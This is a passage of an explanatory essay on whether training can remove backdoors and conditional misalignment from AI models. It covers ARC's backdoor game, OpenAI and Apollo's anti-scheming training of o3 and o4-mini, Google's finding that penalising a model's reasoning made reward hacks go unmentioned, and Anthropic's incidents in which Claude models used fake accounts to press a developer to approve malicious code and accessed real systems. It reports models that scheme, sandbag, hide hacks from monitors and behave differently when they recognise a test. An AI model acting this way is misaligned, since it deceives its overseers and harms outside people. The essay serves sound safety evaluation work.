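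Taken alone, each of the two questions is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker can't make either one a trigger. The attempt fails only if u is 0 or 40, which happens 2 percent of the time. If the defender makes three attempts and takes the majority answer, the failure rate falls to about 0.1 percent. More generally, if the model is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, one attempt fails with probability at most 2ε, whichever input the attacker cares about.

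In practice, inputs are rarely whole numbers that are all equally likely. For real-valued data, the defender must draw points that each look like an ordinary input, but whose answers can be combined to give the answer for the original input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this is possible for certain input distributions when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These methods clean one answer at a time and guarantee that a backdoor can change the cleaned answer by no more than a small fixed amount.

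Another of their methods builds an entire clean model for yes-or-no functions of a string of bits. It requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is roughly one that a few strong correlations with parities can describe. A parity is a function that outputs whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. Changing the answers on a share ε of inputs shifts each correlation by at most 2ε, so the defender can estimate the strong correlations from the suspect model's answers and build a new model from them.

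All these methods need only query access to the model. Their proofs assume nothing about the model that the defender can't check directly, but they do assume something about the true labels. The methods guarantee that the cleaned answers will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and accurate on average, though individual answers may still be wrong.

The random questions also give these methods an advantage over randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input and combines the model's answers to the noisy copies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed smoothing as a defence in 2022, but it works only if the defender knows a limit on how far the trigger changes an input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers throughout a region around the input. These methods draw their questions from the full distribution, so most will fall outside that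 region.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no method for removing a behaviour without detecting it can work for every distribution of data. They note that such a method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real systems.

Language models are far from these classes. To remove the "heron-7" insult in this way, a developer would need a rule for computing the right reply to a tagged prompt from the model's replies to random, unrelated prompts. No such rule is available for language in general. Rewording the prompt would not solve this, because the new versions stay close to the original and may still meet the condition.

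### Models that misbehave without an attacker

ARC developed its game as a model of deceptive alignment. The original function f represents a cooperative model, f* a deceptive one, and the trigger an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The analogy partly holds, since the two models agree on almost all training inputs and a developer can monitor each input at runtime. ARC also argues that ε would probably be small enough for defence to be possible in principle. If the two models disagreed on much more than 1/d of inputs, training would often encounter and correct the disagreements, assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

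The analogy to a deceptive model fails because the trigger is random. A deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves, so the condition would depend on how the model works. Training new models and letting them vote may not help, because a similar learning process produced the deception, and the new models could all make the same mistake.

Removing the behaviour by asking the model random questions has a similar weakness, because it works only if the model answers most of them well. If the condition is that the model has been released, every question the defender asks after release might meet that condition.

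A mechanistic defence might transfer better. The part of the model that detects the end of training should be active on the inputs that trigger misbehaviour and inactive on most others, and a defender might be able to notice this pattern. But Christiano and colleagues point out that few examples of such defences exist.

The impossibility theorems don't apply directly to networks produced by ordinary training either, because they show what a skilled attacker could build. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to create anything like their scrambled circuit. Most trained networks are still hard to understand, though, and ARC regards this informal kind of obfuscation as a potential problem in practice.

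ARC suggests changing the game to reflect these differences. One version would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, to represent a developer's ability to observe training.

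## Evidence of removal in today's large language models

The developer of a large language model usually has no certificate and no known trigger to test. They can only train the model against the unwanted behaviour, observe what it does afterwards, and argue from the results that the behaviour is gone. Developers worry most about unwanted behaviour that appears when the model treats its input as real use rather than a test.

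Whether a model takes a prompt for a test depends on the model, so a tester can't be sure of producing this condition or of noticing when it holds. In that respect, the condition is harder to work with than the factors of RSA-2048, which anyone can at least check for.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an attempt to train scheming out of two models, o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The researchers measured covert actions as a proxy for scheming, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Covert actions deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to the task. Examples in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) include lying, sabotaging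 useful work and deliberately underperforming in tests.

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model written rules and has it reason about them before it acts. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and refuse any task it can't do within the rules. OpenAI hoped the model would then behave well because of the rules, not because it expected to be caught.

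The training covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking rules. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 simulated situations. Different researchers built them independently, using different methods.

| Share of test samples | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes a covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
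| Model mentions in its reasoning that this may be a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, even in kinds of situation absent from training. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than a list of forbidden actions. Some serious failures remained. The models sometimes acted covertly without considering the rules, sometimes considered the rules and broke them anyway, and in a few cases invented new rules.

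The effect was much smaller on conversations that resemble ordinary use. OpenAI has an internal test that uses such conversations to detect deception, such as ChatGPT claiming to have improved a user's code when it has not. Deception in this test fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, a reduction of about 55 percent, compared with 97 percent in the scheming tests. The two tests measure deception differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI does not fully understand the gap. Careless false claims of success may be a different problem from secret rule-breaking. Another possible factor, according to OpenAI, is that the models recognised the scheming tests as tests.

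### How much test recognition could explain

Recognising a test changes how o3 behaves. The researchers edited its written reasoning and let it continue from there. o3 took covert actions more often when they removed remarks about being tested, and less often when they added such remarks.

In one test, Apollo Research asked o3 to grade a transcript in which the model had deliberately underperformed, and told it that the developers would not release it if anyone found out about the underperformance. o3 sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had worked out that the request was a test of its alignment. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and graded dishonestly.

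The figures in the table limit how much of the improvement could come from the models recognising a test and saying so. Suppose every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. Its rate would then have been 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9 percent, still far below the 13 percent before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8 percent, against 8.7 percent before training. On this worst-case assumption, stated recognition could explain most of o4-mini's improvement, but not all of it.

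A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Suppose that the trained o4-mini never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of the tests, silently or not. Its covert-action rate when it does not recognise a test is then

0.3% / (1 − r).

If r is 50 percent, this rate is 0.6 percent, and if r is 90 percent, it is 3 percent. If the training had only improved the model's recognition of tests, the rate would still be the original 8.7 percent, which requires r to be about 97 percent. That seems unlikely for a model that mentioned a test in 5.5 percent of samples. But a developer can't rule out the values in between, and the rate in real use varies widely across them.

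The problem is likely to be worse in newer models. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that taught capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0 percent in the early version to 20.6 percent in the late one. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used for production models also increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour has fallen in the most capable models, but it would also fall if the models had only become better at guessing what graders want. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

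### Reasoning that no longer mentions the behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research relied heavily on reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI warns that this works only if training doesn't put pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when training did this by accident.

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives results from a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions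 became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, judging by the signs in its solutions, 1,260 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it took silently would have risen from 112 to about 459. Although shortcuts had become more common overall, a developer who counted only those the model admitted to would have seen a 10 percent improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent improvement.

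In a similar Google run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

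Other companies have had the same problem. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists grading pressure on Claude's written reasoning among Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures. Deliberative alignment also shapes the reasoning, but by training the model to cite the rules there. When such a model quotes a rule and then follows it, the quotation is weak evidence that the rule determined the action.

### Incidents and records of use

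Developers can also look for misbehaviour outside tests designed to provoke it. They could examine several such incidents from 2026, although these happened during evaluations of hacking skills rather than in ordinary use.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

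Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. Repeating the exercise can't settle this, because the models would behave well under either explanation. The number of runs is a smaller problem, though by the 3/n rule even 43 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7 percent.

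In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models might have left those systems alone if they had known the systems were real, so developers can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model behave better.

A developer searching for incidents like these can miss some by leaving out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of these incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company later found the fourth incident there. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search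 found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that detects just under half of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Claude did the reviewing, so the result would not reveal a blind spot it shares with the models it reviewed.

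### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combined the company's evidence in a formal argument and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. The previous report had rated this risk "very low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden misalignment that is pervasive, meaning present across situations. For context-dependent misalignment, which is the conditional kind, its main claim is the weaker one that the expected harm is low. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

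The claim about pervasive misalignment rests on four others, each of which supports calling such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They concern earlier Anthropic models, deliberately adversarial training processes, the current models' training, and an assessment of the current models. How much they strengthen the case together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of misaligned models will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if both miss the same models. A model that recognises tests could cause such shared errors.

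METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

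If a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not it would misbehave given the chance. The agreement that the risk is low is therefore hardly evidence that training has removed anything, and the main reason for it will weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had already raised another reason for doubt, which is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over how much test awareness weakened the company's alignment assessment. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic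 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had raised the possibility that misaligned reasoning could continue without becoming obvious in the evaluations.

METR describes its October review as relatively lightweight. It based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and METR says its feedback did not change any conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced broader access for outside evaluators.

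### An audit of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that anti-scheming training removed covert actions from o3 and o4-mini. An auditor first has to decide what the claim means. The most modest version is a claim about outputs, that the models take covert actions in at most a small share ε of cases in real use. The table lists the published evidence and what the auditor would have to assume for each item to support this version.

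| Evidence | Result | Assumption left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in over 180 new situations | Covert actions fall about 30-fold | The models treat these situations like real use, and real use contains nothing much worse |
| Conversations resembling real use | Deception falls from 31.4% to 14.2% | The scoring catches deception that looks like an honest answer |
| The models' written reasoning | Mentions of tests in about 5% of samples | The models write down what determines their actions |
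| Edits to o3's reasoning | Covert actions rise without remarks about tests | Deleting the remark also deletes the belief |
| A hidden goal planted in o4-mini | Training largely suppresses it | Goals that arise naturally respond to training as planted ones do |
| Further training of o4-mini in other skills | Covert actions rise from 0.3% to 0.8% | Longer or different training would not restore more |

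Some of these tests covered only one of the two models, so the auditor also has to assume that the other would have responded the same way.

The new situations give the strongest support, but they are not a random sample. Even if they were, and the behaviour had appeared in none of the 180, it could still occur in up to 1.7 percent of situations.

The hidden goal is the closest thing here to a planted backdoor. The researchers trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, which they called "GPT-5", and then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model mostly followed the rules afterwards, but further attempts to provoke it still sometimes led it to break them in pursuit of the goal. These failures are enough for an auditor to reject a claim of complete removal without looking inside the network. The experiment was easier than the case developers fear, because the researchers did not teach the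 model to resist the anti-scheming training.

The results of further training are more encouraging. The rate of covert actions nearly tripled, but this reversed only about 6 percent of the earlier reduction. But Apollo Research noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. The result also can't replace a retraining test, because the further training was in other skills.

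An auditor with access to the weights could collect other kinds of evidence, each of which depends on an assumption too:

- **Attacks on activations.** If no small perturbation brings out covert actions, the auditor still has to assume that a real opportunity changes the activations no more than the attack did, and that the search found the worst perturbation.
- **Probes for test recognition.** The auditor can train a probe on prompts that are tests and prompts that come from real users. These labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model believes about it. A probe that fails may also be weaker than the best possible one.

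A retraining test is the most practical addition, because the planted goal makes a good control possible. The auditor would take two copies of o4-mini, one with the planted goal and one without, give both the same anti-scheming training, and then retrain both on the same few examples of sabotage. If the copy that once had the goal learned to sabotage sooner, part of the goal probably survived. If both learned at the same rate, the auditor could conclude that the goal was gone only by assuming that this retraining would have revealed any remnant.
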